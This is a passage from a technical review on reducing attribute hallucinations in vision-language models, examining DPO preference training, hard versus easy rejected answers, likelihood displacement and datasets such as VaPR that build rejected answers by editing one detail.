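However, there is substantial evidence that step-by-step reasoning can reduce hallucinations. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks and found a significant reduction in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

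The main difference is where the facts come from. Kim and colleagues used text questions that asked a model to judge a proposed answer to a medical question, recognise that none of the options was correct, or recall the title of a research article. A patient's symptoms stated in a question stay in the model's input exactly as written, and a later step can return to them. With a photograph, the model first has to turn visual evidence into words, and a description such as "solid oak" may be wrong before any reasoning begins.

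The remaining errors fit this explanation. Between 64% and 72% of them were failures of causal or temporal reasoning. Working through a problem more carefully can prevent such failures, but careful reasoning about loads can't correct the error when a model has misidentified a shelf.

The comparisons also differ in design. Kim and colleagues asked the same model a question with and without the instruction to think step by step. Fang and colleagues compared models with different training, so some of the additional hallucinations may come from that training rather than from writing a trace.

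Reasoning can help with images too if its steps direct the model back to the visual evidence. In Kim and colleagues' method for writing radiology reports, the model identifies the anatomy, looks for abnormalities, and then draws a conclusion. The method reduced catastrophic hallucinations by 38% compared with conventional report generation. For the shelf, the model would similarly describe the edges, the grain at the corners and the brackets before naming the material.

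### Whether people and models notice the error

Fluent explanations can make people trust a wrong answer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) cites several studies in which plausible explanations led users to rely too much on inaccurate predictions. However, some work on text questions found that explanations helped people detect errors. *Believing without Seeing* also found that showing users scores for an explanation's quality, including how well it matched the image, could reduce this overreliance.

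*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes a model that received a greyscale photograph and answered "fall", explaining that the trees were green and the grass was dry. Without colour in the input, "green" could only be a guess. But someone looking at the original colour photograph might see that the trees are green and wrongly conclude that the model can recognise colour.

Developers often use another VLM as the judge, but a judge with the same visual weakness may accept "solid oak" for the same reason the first model wrote it. *VIABLE* (2026) tests for such blind spots by inserting known failures, including perception errors, into answers and asking a model judge to name them. The answers are written for people with visual impairments, who are the least able to catch a false description themselves.

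There is little direct evidence on how often people or models overlook a misidentified material in an otherwise sound argument. Until there is more, it seems safest to check the visual claims separately from the reasoning, as Uppaal and colleagues do, so that a convincing conclusion can't make up for an unsupported premise.

### Preference pairs made of whole traces

If the error begins in the trace, preference training can compare traces as well as answers. Fang and colleagues started with 20,000 image-question pairs. They fine-tuned each model on its own traces after removing the 10% of tokens that a separate program rated least important. They then built preference pairs. The chosen response in each pair was the model's own trace, with minimal corrections by the stronger Qwen3-VL, followed by a reference answer.

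Each chosen response was paired with three rejected ones. The first was the model's ordinary response, and the second was its response with 30% of the image masked. For the third, the researchers instructed the model to rely on its language prior, write a plausible trace and answer, and include details that seemed related to the image but had no support in it. The prompt allowed the model to ignore the image when necessary. Given a photograph of the veneered shelf, the model might then write a confident trace about solid oak.

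The first term of the training loss applies DPO to the traces alone, comparing the corrected trace with each of the three rejected ones. The second term makes the same comparison with each trace and its answer together. The third discourages the model from making the chosen response less likely than it was under the reference model.

The results were consistent but modest. Across five reasoning models of about 7 billion parameters, the share of image descriptions with a hallucinated object fell by 1.7 to 5.4 points. The largest fall was from 40.7% to 35.3%, for Orsta-R1. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Fang and colleagues do not report attribute results separately, but they also had a GPT-4-series model compare descriptions with detailed human annotations that include attributes. By this measure, Orsta-R1's share of hallucinated sentences fell from 30.6% to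 26.3%.

Leaving out the rejected traces from masked images and misleading prompts raised that share to 28.4%, so these traces contributed to the gain. The experiment removed both kinds together, so the separate effect of the language-leaning prompt is unknown. Preference training did not help every model on every measure. For R1-Onevision, 36.7% of sentences were hallucinated after the first fine-tuning stage alone, compared with 37.9% after the full method. Qwen3-VL sometimes failed to correct a trace properly, so some chosen traces probably still contained errors.

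A follow-up by an overlapping team found a weakness in comparing whole responses. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, observed that such training changed the answers faster than the traces. Training on pairs with identical traces and different answers produced a similar hallucination rate. The form of the DPO loss allows this, because a response's log-ratio $\rho$ between the trained model and the reference model is the sum of one part for the trace and one for the answer:

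$$\rho(c,a)=\rho(c)+\rho(a\mid c)$$

The loss depends only on the total, so the model can lower it by changing the answer and leaving the false premise in the trace. Kong and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the correct answer $a_w$ fixed and compares its probability after a good trace $c_w$ and a corrupted one $c_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho(a_w\mid c_w)-\rho(a_w\mid c_l)\,]\big)$$

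They found good traces by searching through the model's own possible reasoning steps and scoring them with a verifier. To corrupt a trace, they deleted the 20% of its tokens with the most attention to the image. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 36.7% to 21.7% for R1-Onevision and from 34.0% to 21.3% for MM-Eureka, and fell less for two other models. In a test of the method's components, removing the new term reduced performance the most.

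The new term makes the answer depend more on the trace, but it doesn't directly make the model more likely to write a good trace. That still depends on the ordinary DPO loss, which Kong and colleagues kept. The corrupted traces also leave out visual evidence instead of including false evidence. Deleting "oak" from the shelf trace leaves a gap in the argument, whereas the original error was a complete and convincing sentence. Kong and colleagues suggest adding subtler corruptions, such as small logical inconsistencies and conflicts with common sense.

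Comparing complete traces has another drawback for attribute errors. If the rejected trace is "The shelf is solid oak, so it will bear 40 kg", DPO pushes down the probability of every token in it, including the sound inference from oak to 40 kg. Ending both traces once they have named the material would confine the penalty to the false claim. The chosen trace would then be "The chipped corner shows chipboard under an oak veneer", and the rejected one "The shelf is solid oak".

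## What makes a rejected answer a hard negative

A rejected answer can be hard because its wording is close to that of the chosen answer, or because the model being trained is likely to write it. Wadhawan and colleagues use the first sense, with rejected answers that match the chosen ones in style and length but differ in content. This idea comes from the training of image-text matching models. In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues use the second sense and count a rejected answer as hard if the model gives its words a high average probability.

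For a photograph of a plastic mug, "The mug is ceramic" is hard in both senses, while other answers are hard in only one or neither.

| Rejected answer (chosen: "The mug is plastic.") | Close in wording | Likely for the model |
|---|---|---|
| "The mug is ceramic." | Yes | Yes |
| "The mug is denim." | Yes | No |
| "This is a classic glazed coffee mug, perfect for a cosy morning at the desk." | No | Yes |
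| "Seven ferries leave the harbour at dawn." | No | No |

A model can also produce pairs that are hard in both senses without any editing. *HII-DPO* (2026) describes sampling answers from the model and keeping pairs that open identically, then diverge at a sentence that is accurate in one answer and contains a hallucinated object in the other.

### What one training step changes

The gradient of the DPO loss shows why both senses matter. Let $u$ be the quantity inside the logistic function:

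$$u = \beta\,[\,\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\,], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(u)$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's probabilities change with the weights $\theta$, and the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

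A training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ sets the strength of the push. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this factor.

For the mug pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so $u$ is 0 and the weight is 0.5. Once the gap between the two log-ratios has grown to 20, $u$ is 2 and the weight is 0.12. But a gap of 20 multiplies the odds of "plastic" against "ceramic" by about 485 million, far more than correcting one word requires. Going from 20% "plastic" and 60% "ceramic" to the reverse takes a gap of only 2.2, at which the weight is still 0.45. On a one-word pair, the weight therefore stays close to its initial value long after the model gives the right answer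 the higher probability.

The weight also ignores how plausible the rejected answer was to begin with. "Denim" starts at 0.5 just as "ceramic" does, because the log-ratios record only what training has changed. But the two pushes achieve different things. Suppose, as a simplification, that training adjusts the logits for the next word directly. After "The mug is", a step on the pair raises the logit of "plastic" and lowers that of the rejected word by the same amount. If that amount is 0.5 and the remaining 20% of the probability belongs to other words, the results are:

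| | "plastic" | "ceramic" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the step | 20% | 60% |
| After rejecting "denim" | 29% | 53% |
| After rejecting "ceramic" | 37% | 41% |

Rejecting "denim" spends half of the step on a word that the model would almost never have written.

How closely the two answers match in wording determines which words drive the training update. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If one answer begins "The mug is plastic" and the other "The mug is ceramic", the terms for "The mug is" are the same in both and cancel in the gradient. The terms for "plastic", "ceramic" and the words after them remain. Later words don't cancel even if they are identical, because the model predicts them after "plastic" in one answer and after "ceramic" in the other.

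The rejected answer might instead be "What a cosy desk! A beautiful ceramic mug sits beside the laptop, just waiting for a fresh morning coffee." Almost nothing in it cancels against the chosen answer, so training pushes down about 20 words, including "ceramic" but also accurate ones such as "laptop". The model can lower the loss just by writing shorter and plainer answers. If each of the 20 words becomes less likely by one unit of log-probability, the gap between the two answers reaches 20 and the pair's weight in training drops to 0.12, possibly before the model has learned anything about the mug's material. *HII-DPO* compares single sentences for a similar reason, since a rejected answer may contain a good deal of correct information.

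### The argument for hard negatives

The case for training on such pairs rests on four premises:

1. The two answers differ only in the false detail.
2. The model can see the difference in the image.
3. Choosing between the answers requires the image.
4. What the model learns from these objects carries over to new ones.

If all four conditions hold, the model can lower its loss only by connecting the word "plastic" with visible signs of plastic, and it will then do the same for a chair that was not in its training data.

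Changing one word doesn't always change exactly one detail. If an editor replaces "ceramic" with "plastic" in "a ceramic mug with a chipped glaze", the answer still mentions a glaze, which a plastic mug would not have, so the model can spot the edited answer from the text alone. An edit may also leave the answer true, as when "metal" replaces "steel".

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, suspect that mislabelled pairs of this kind weakened one of their experiments. They sorted preference pairs by difficulty and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on each quarter. They measured difficulty in two ways. One was how differently the two answers matched the image according to CLIP, an image-text matching model. The other was the difference between the log-probabilities that LLaVA itself gave the answers. A smaller difference meant a harder pair. Before training, 54.7% of the model's descriptions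 on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object. Afterwards, the shares were:

| Training pairs | Sorted by match with the image | Sorted by the model's own probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hardest quarter | 41.3% | 46.7% |
| Second quarter | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Third quarter | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Easiest quarter | 52.7% | 46.3% |

Pairs whose two answers matched the image about equally well were clearly more useful. Sorting by the model's own probabilities showed no such trend, and on AMBER's descriptions the hardest quarter did worst, with a rate of 35.4% against 30.5% to 32.4% for the others. Qiu and colleagues attribute the hardest pairs' poor results to noise, including "rejected" answers that were in fact correct. A hard negative is close to being true, so the hardest pairs are also the most likely to be mislabeled. This experiment measured invented objects, so the pattern could differ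 for materials.

The assumption that the model can see the difference is false for some models and materials, as the tests on materials without familiar shapes showed. If a plastic mug and a ceramic one look identical to the model, training can only make it more or less likely to say "ceramic" for both, as with the closed boxes discussed earlier.

### Choosing without looking

Suppose a model often calls plastic mugs ceramic, so a developer collects photographs of plastic mugs and marks "plastic" as better than "ceramic" for each one. The model can learn to rank every pair correctly by making "plastic" more likely after "The mug is", whatever the photograph shows. It would also rank new pairs of the same kind correctly, but it would call ceramic mugs plastic.

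How much this shortcut pays depends on the mix of pairs. Let $p$ be the share that prefer "plastic", with the rest preferring "ceramic", and suppose the model ignores the image and shifts its log-odds towards "plastic" by the same amount $g$ every time. The average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -p \log \sigma(\beta g) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\beta g)$$

and the lowest value it can reach is $-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. If every pair prefers "plastic", the loss can approach zero. If 80% do, it can fall to 0.50. If the pairs are evenly split, the lowest value is 0.69, which is where training began. With balanced pairs, then, a model that ignores the image gains nothing. It can lower the loss only by shifting towards "plastic" for photographs of plastic mugs and towards "ceramic" for the others.

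Balanced pairs don't reward the model for learning to favor one word regardless of the image, but they also don't directly remove a preference it already has, since DPO measures changes from the reference model. If the model starts with odds of three to one for "ceramic" on every photograph, its log-odds for "plastic" are −1.10. Training that raises those log-odds by 1 for plastic mugs and lowers them by 1 for ceramic mugs brings them to −0.10 for plastic mugs, so "ceramic" is still slightly more likely. The shift has to exceed 1.10 before "plastic" becomes the more likely answer.

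The balance also has to hold for every cue in the text. If questions about travel mugs always have the answer "plastic" and questions about teacups always have the answer "ceramic", the model can infer the answer from the object's name, even if the dataset as a whole is evenly split. Similarly, if one program writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the model can learn to tell them apart by style.

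*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) gives good evidence that reward models trained on preferences about images and text learn text-only shortcuts. Removing the image barely lowered the models' accuracy on test data from the same source, but the shortcuts failed on data from other sources. DPO should be open to the same problem because it fits an implicit reward to the same kind of pairs, though it doesn't train a separate reward model.

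Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, raise a more general objection. DPO scores both answers against one fixed input, so nothing in the loss rewards a stronger preference when the model has more evidence. They measured how much the preference for the true answer grew when they added a helpful caption to the image and question:

$$\mathrm{CPG} = \beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]_{\text{with caption}} - \beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]_{\text{without caption}}$$

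For DPO and two of its variants, this contextual preference gain (CPG) was close to zero for most pairs. Models with a higher gain hallucinated less.

The image was present in both conditions, so this doesn't prove that DPO ignores pictures. A model that used the image well might have little to gain from a caption. Ko and colleagues showed that rewarding the gain helps. They added the term $-\log\sigma(\mathrm{CPG})$ to the loss, along with an ordinary DPO term for the input without the caption, so that the model couldn't increase the gain just by getting worse without the caption. The hallucination rate of Qwen2-VL-2B on Object HalBench fell by a relative 36%. Balanced pairs apply a similar pressure using two photographs of different mugs.

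### Whether the lesson carries over

A model trained on mugs may learn to recognise plastic in general or only in mugs. The evidence that models learn more broadly comes mostly from text. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of the DPO update that raises chosen answers from the part that lowers rejected ones. Lowering rejected answers had no clear effect on how the model handled material resembling the training data, but later in training it did affect how the model handled other material. The paper suggests that this may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

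A single update can also change the probability of answers outside the pair. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one and had a negligible effect on unrelated answers. Training on "The mug is plastic" should therefore make "It's made of plastic" more likely too. But both answer the same question, and the effect may not extend from a mug to a chair. The adapter results described earlier give reason for caution, since training on several materials together improved five words and made leather worse. Developers can test whether the effect extends to new objects by leaving whole types of object out of the training set, for instance by training on mugs and bowls and testing on chairs.

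### When both answers become less likely

Near-identical pairs also have a drawback. As the first mug example showed, the DPO loss can fall even if both answers become less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell on test data after DPO. Pal and colleagues (2024) had linked the drop in the probability of chosen answers to pairs that differ by only a few words.

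Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

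where $C$ is a positive number that combines the learning rate, $\beta$ and the weight $\sigma(-u)$. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the weight changes that would raise one answer would also raise the other. Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The chosen answer then changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. The gap has grown by $3C$, as the loss requires, but the true answer has become less likely.

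Yuan and colleagues then worked out how training changes the probability of each word in the chosen answer when the rejected answer differs by one word in the middle. In their simplified model, the words before the difference keep the same probability, the differing word becomes more likely, and the shared words after it become less likely. For example, the chosen answer might be "The mug is plastic and stands on a desk", with "ceramic" replacing "plastic" in the rejected one. If the model gives "stands" a probability of 0.9 after "plastic and" and 0.8 after "ceramic and", training pushes its logit up by 0.1 in the chosen answer and down by 0.2 in the rejected one, because the size of the push is one minus the word's probability. The two contexts are so similar that both pushes affect much the same weights, and the net effect is downward. The total fall is larger when the shared ending is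 longer.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The probability of the chosen answer rose when the whole answer was "Positive" or "Negative". It fell when the word "sentiment" came after the label, and fell further when the ending was "sentiment based on my judgement".

Yuan and colleagues' result assumes that the shared words are at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one, which may not hold for hallucinations. If a model assigns a high probability to the mug being ceramic, it might also assign a higher probability to the rest of the sentence after the rejected word "ceramic", and the net effect of training would then be to raise the probability of those shared words. Still, ending both answers once they have named the material, as suggested above for reasoning traces, is an easy precaution that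 leaves few shared words whose probability could fall.

Stopping early is not a complete solution. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed displacement with one-word answers and a single training prompt. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and some of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". Training the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely.

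Yuan and colleagues had derived that one-word answers are safe, but they assumed that training changes only the model's last layer. Razin and colleagues let the earlier layers change too. Each word $z$ has an output vector $W_z$, and their analysis shows that the words which gain most are those with the largest inner product

$$\langle W_z,\ W_{w} - W_{l}\rangle$$

where $W_w$ and $W_l$ belong to the chosen and rejected words. If the vectors for "plastic" and "ceramic" are similar, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, including perhaps the part that means "material of a mug". The word that gains could then be a third one, such as "silicone".

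For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity inside the model. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the internal vectors from which the model predicts each answer's tokens, their score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Training on pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the chosen answers more. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as the cause, did not predict this drop. If two answers differ only in their last word, their sums are the same and the score is zero, the highest possible value when the sums are equally long.

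Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers, and its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Most pairs contained two refusals, and training made the rejected one less likely without making the preferred one more likely.

The recommendation to train on clearly distinct answers is nearly the opposite of the advice to use hard negatives. The conflict arises partly because the pairs differ in content. Both answers in a pair of refusals are acceptable, whereas one of the two mug answers is false, so the model can learn from the difference. But the mechanism depends on how similar the answers are inside the model, so correct labels don't prevent it.

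A falling probability is also harmless when the probability moves to another wording of the same answer, such as from "The mug is plastic" to "It's a plastic mug". *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that a fall can even be part of successful learning when preferences reflect many qualities at once, because the model spreads its probability over a wider range of good answers. That argument suits open-ended requests better than a question about a mug's material, which has one correct answer.

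### Proposed fixes

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, penalises the model whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)] - \lambda \max(0,\,-\rho(y_w))\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier example where "plastic" fell from 0.2 to 0.1 and "ceramic" from 0.6 to 0.075, the ordinary DPO loss still dropped from 0.69 to 0.63. With $\lambda = 1$, the DPO-Positive loss rises to 1.01 instead. There is no penalty if "plastic" becomes more likely. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on summarisation, DPO-Positive and other methods with an explicit term for the chosen answer did raise its probability.

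Other proposals change the update or the data. Yuan and colleagues suggest scaling the two gradients to the same length, or comparing only the words that distinguish the answers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to updates on rejected answers that grow fastest where the loss curves most steeply, and trains in a way that avoids such regions. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the KL penalty that would keep the probabilities of both answers from falling towards zero. Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates more by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, than by adding a supervised term for the chosen answer.

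For attribute pairs, such strict filtering would probably discard the most useful examples. A penalty like the one in DPO-Positive fits better, because the developer knows that "plastic" is correct and has no reason to let it become less likely.

### Easy negatives that keep distorting training

Easy negatives also carry a risk, because they can make the model more confident in the wrong answer. To lower a word's log-probability, training lowers its logit and raises every other word's logit in proportion to that other word's current probability. The wrong answer, "ceramic", starts out three times as likely as "plastic", so pushing down "denim" on its own would raise the logit of "ceramic" three times as much. After a step of size one, the odds of "ceramic" against "plastic" would go from 3 to about 4.5.

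Lowering the probability of a rejected answer can shift probability onto whatever the model already rated most likely, which researchers call the squeezing effect. In the pair "plastic" against "denim", raising the probability of the chosen word cancels this effect, because both words follow the same opening. The effect doesn't cancel when the answers diverge early and the rejected one continues through contexts that the chosen one never reaches. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the squeezing effect to explain why DPO tends to work better with rejected answers that the model might have generated itself.

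Zhang, Cai and colleagues designed cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO) to limit this effect in VLMs. The ordinary DPO weight does shrink as the gap grows, but they argue that it shrinks too slowly. When the model's implied preference for the chosen answer is between 80% and 99%, the weight is still between 0.2 and 0.01, and many moderately easy pairs stay in that range. Their method therefore scales down the rejected answer's part of the loss:

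$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CW}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - w_c\,\rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad w_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}(y_l) - \ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}(y_l)$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected answer under the current model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the default settings as $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}} = -3$ and $\tau = 1$. With these settings, a rejected answer averaging −0.5 gets a weight of 0.92, and one averaging −8 gets less than 0.01.

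The average works poorly for one-word edits, however. Suppose the model gives "denim" a log-probability of −14, or a probability of about one in a million, and gives the other four tokens in "The mug is denim." probabilities near 1. The average is then −2.8 and the cooling weight is 0.55, compared with 0.95 for "ceramic". The method treats an absurd material as a moderately hard negative because the ordinary words around it raise the average. Computing the weight from the differing word alone would avoid this.

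Before the preference stage, CW-DPO uses supervised fine-tuning that also includes wrong answers. The paper says that this stage keeps wrong answers from becoming too unlikely, but the formula penalises the model when they become too likely. The results suggest that the stage helps, but this discrepancy leaves it unclear why.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B with captions in which GPT-4o had changed a small detail. They scored the model's captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with captions written by people, and its general ability with MMMU:

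| Training | CIDEr | MMMU |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 136.5 | 71.8% |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1% |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6% |
| CW-DPO with a constant weight | 141.5 | 73.6% |
| CW-DPO without filtering out very easy negatives | 137.4 | 73.4% |

In a separate test on 10,000 simple examples, DPO changed the model's output probabilities about three times as much as CW-DPO. It also made the model overconfident, raising the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 0.12 to 0.25. With CW-DPO, the gap stayed between 0.08 and 0.10.

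The last two rows of the table suggest that the cooling weight matters less than the name implies. Replacing it with a constant lowered the CIDEr score by about one point, while keeping the easiest negatives lowered it by five. The earlier version of the paper nevertheless describes the cooling weight as the main source of the improvement. None of these tests measures attribute hallucination, and a caption can overlap heavily with a human-written one while naming the wrong material.

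Qiu and colleagues also found that easy pairs dominate ordinary DPO. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 180,000 pairs barely reduced the share of its AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination, from 36.4% to 35.7%, and lowered its accuracy on SEED-Bench, a general test, from 66.1% to 57.8%. They then raised $\beta$ for easier pairs, so that the weight on those pairs would shrink sooner. The hallucination rate fell to 28.0% and SEED-Bench accuracy recovered to 64.8%.

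Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they saw no consistent gain from deleting easy pairs outright, whether they removed 10%, 25% or 50% of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues' filter removes only negatives to which the model already assigns extremely low probability, whereas deleting up to half of a dataset also discards varied examples that the model could still learn from.

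## Writing rejected answers by changing one detail

A developer who has the true answer "The mug is plastic" can make a hard negative by changing one word. A language model can do this for thousands of answers at little cost. But the first researchers to build such data changed much more than one detail, which gave models other ways to tell the two answers apart.

### Corrected answers and injected errors

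Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, had a VLM describe photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed annotations of objects, attributes and relations. They used GPT-4 to compare each description with the annotations and correct the errors. The corrected text was the chosen answer, and the original was the rejected one.

The two answers therefore had different authors, and the model could lower its DPO loss by learning to write like GPT-4. When the researchers trained on these pairs, the model became less fluent and eventually repeated the same word or sentence. They solved this by having GPT-4 rewrite both answers, so that both were in GPT-4's style. They called the method HA-DPO and used about 16,000 pairs from 2,000 images.

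HA-DPO raised the accuracy of MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, from 51.1% to 86.1% on the easiest version of POPE. The share of questions MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to fell from 98.7% to 42.2%. These figures imply that its false-positive rate fell from about 98% to 6%, while its false-negative rate rose from almost zero to 22%. In its descriptions, the share of sentences with any kind of hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%. Much of the 35-point accuracy gain therefore came from reducing a bias toward answering "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B, which didn't have this bias, gained less than two points on every version of POPE.

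Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, took 17,000 answers from LLaVA's training data, treated them as correct, and had GPT-4V add errors to make the rejected answers. In a description, GPT-4V could add an object that often appears in such scenes, change a relation or number, or alter an attribute such as a colour. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs lowered its sentence-level CHAIR score from 66.8% to 39.6% but hardly changed its POPE score. The full method, POVID, adds a second stage with distorted images. Neither CHAIR nor POPE measures attributes, so the results don't show whether changing colours in the rejected answers made the model better at colours.

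GPT-4V could also change several details at once. In one published example, two men are in a boat with a television. The rejected text mentions nonexistent fishing poles three times, describes a standing man as seated, and has both men watching the television when only one is. A model can learn to reject this text from the fishing poles alone.

*PhysGame* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to physical events, using gameplay videos with glitches, such as a motorcycle that sends a car flying into the air. GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers from the video and its title, and the rejected answers from a misleading title and a single frame shrunk to one sixteenth of its original height and width.

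They trained a video model on 34,358 of these pairs and about 17,000 general ones, then tested it on 880 multiple-choice questions about glitches. They also trained a version built on Vicuna, an older language model.

| Questions about | Built on Qwen2-7B | Built on Vicuna-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| All glitches | 56.7% → 59.5% | 44.7% → 48.2% |
| Rigidity | 51.4% → 62.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% |
| Colour | 64.4% → 57.8% | 28.9% → 31.1% |
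| Shape | 50.0% → 37.5% | 31.2% → 37.5% |

DPO improved both models' averages, but the scores for rigidity, colour and shape each rose in one model and fell in the other. The percentages are consistent with 74 questions on rigidity, 45 on colour and 32 on shape, so the first model's losses amount to three answers on colour and four on shape. The scores for individual attributes are too noisy to show whether training helped with any one of them.

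An answer based on a tiny frame and the wrong title may describe a completely different event, which makes it an easy negative. But giving GPT-4o more frames for writing the rejected answers didn't improve the trained model's accuracy, which was 59.5% with one frame, 58.1% with two and 57.8% with four. More frames make a rejected answer more plausible but also more likely to be true.

### How VaPR edits an answer

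Wadhawan and colleagues tried to control what changes between the two answers. Their dataset, VaPR, has 30,000 pairs and cost about $300 to generate with GPT-4o.

They began with the 665,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5. They removed tasks without images, multiple-choice questions, requests for object coordinates, and questions about reading text, which left about 270,000. They kept yes/no questions but expanded the replies into sentences, such as "Yes, the batter's ankles are twisted."

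VaPR then sorts the examples into ten categories by searching the questions for keywords. Color, size, counting and spatial reasoning each have their own category. Questions that match several categories go into a mixed one, and questions without any keyword go into a general "object" category, which covers types, materials and actions. VaPR therefore doesn't separate pairs about materials from pairs about actions, such as what a cat is doing.

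GPT-4o then edited a sample from each category. It received the question, the true answer and instructions for that category. For colours, the instructions told it to change every colour in the answer, keep the other wording as close as possible, and choose colours that were realistic for the object. For yes/no questions, it reversed the answer. Two of the published edits are:

| Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
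|---|---|---|
| What type of flooring is in the room? | The room has hard wood floors. | The room has carpeted floors. |
| What color are the couches in the living room? | The couches in the living room are black. | The couches in the living room are orange. |

The method edits only the text, without using the image. Wadhawan and colleagues chose this approach because language models understand text more reliably than VLMs understand images. Without the image, however, the editor can't check whether its new answer is false. For example, "carpeted floors" is partly true if the room also has a carpeted area.

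A language model choosing substitutes tends to reuse the same few. If most of the false colours were yellow, the vision-language model being trained could lower its loss by making "yellow" less likely for every image. To prevent this, the researchers kept a penalty list of the most common substitutes, updated it after every ten edits, and told GPT-4o not to use anything on it. If GPT-4o used a listed colour anyway, they let it try once more before returning the example to the pool. They kept similar lists for numbers and for the kinds of detail changed in long descriptions.

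The lists reduce repetition but may encourage unusual substitutes. The published examples include a turquoise living room, teal envelopes and a subway train in pink, turquoise and white. Such colours are probably much rarer in the chosen answers. Suppose "turquoise" appears in 1% of chosen answers and 5% of rejected ones, and never in both answers of a pair. A model that always ranks the answer with "turquoise" lower would be right on about five in six of the pairs containing the word, without using the image. Developers could remove this cue by drawing the false colours from the chosen answers to other questions, at the rates they appear there.

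Some edits must change several words to stay consistent. If an editor turns a bathroom into a kitchen, the bathtub has to become something like an oven. GPT-4o usually made such follow-up changes. Qwen3-32B, an open model that the researchers tried as a cheaper editor, sometimes left the bathtub in place, which makes the false answer easy to spot from the text alone. The problem was worst in long descriptions and abstract reasoning, so the researchers left those two types of examples out of the Qwen3 dataset. Models trained on the remaining 8,000 pairs reached 99% of the performance of models trained on 10,000 pairs edited by GPT-4o.

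For long descriptions, VaPR changes many details instead of one. GPT-4o listed the details in a description and then changed a random 50% to 75% of them. In one example, a green jet with white and pink accents becomes a yellow jet with purple and orange accents, tall buildings become short, and people standing next to the jet move into the distance. A model can rank this pair correctly by detecting any one of the changes.

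### Checking the pairs

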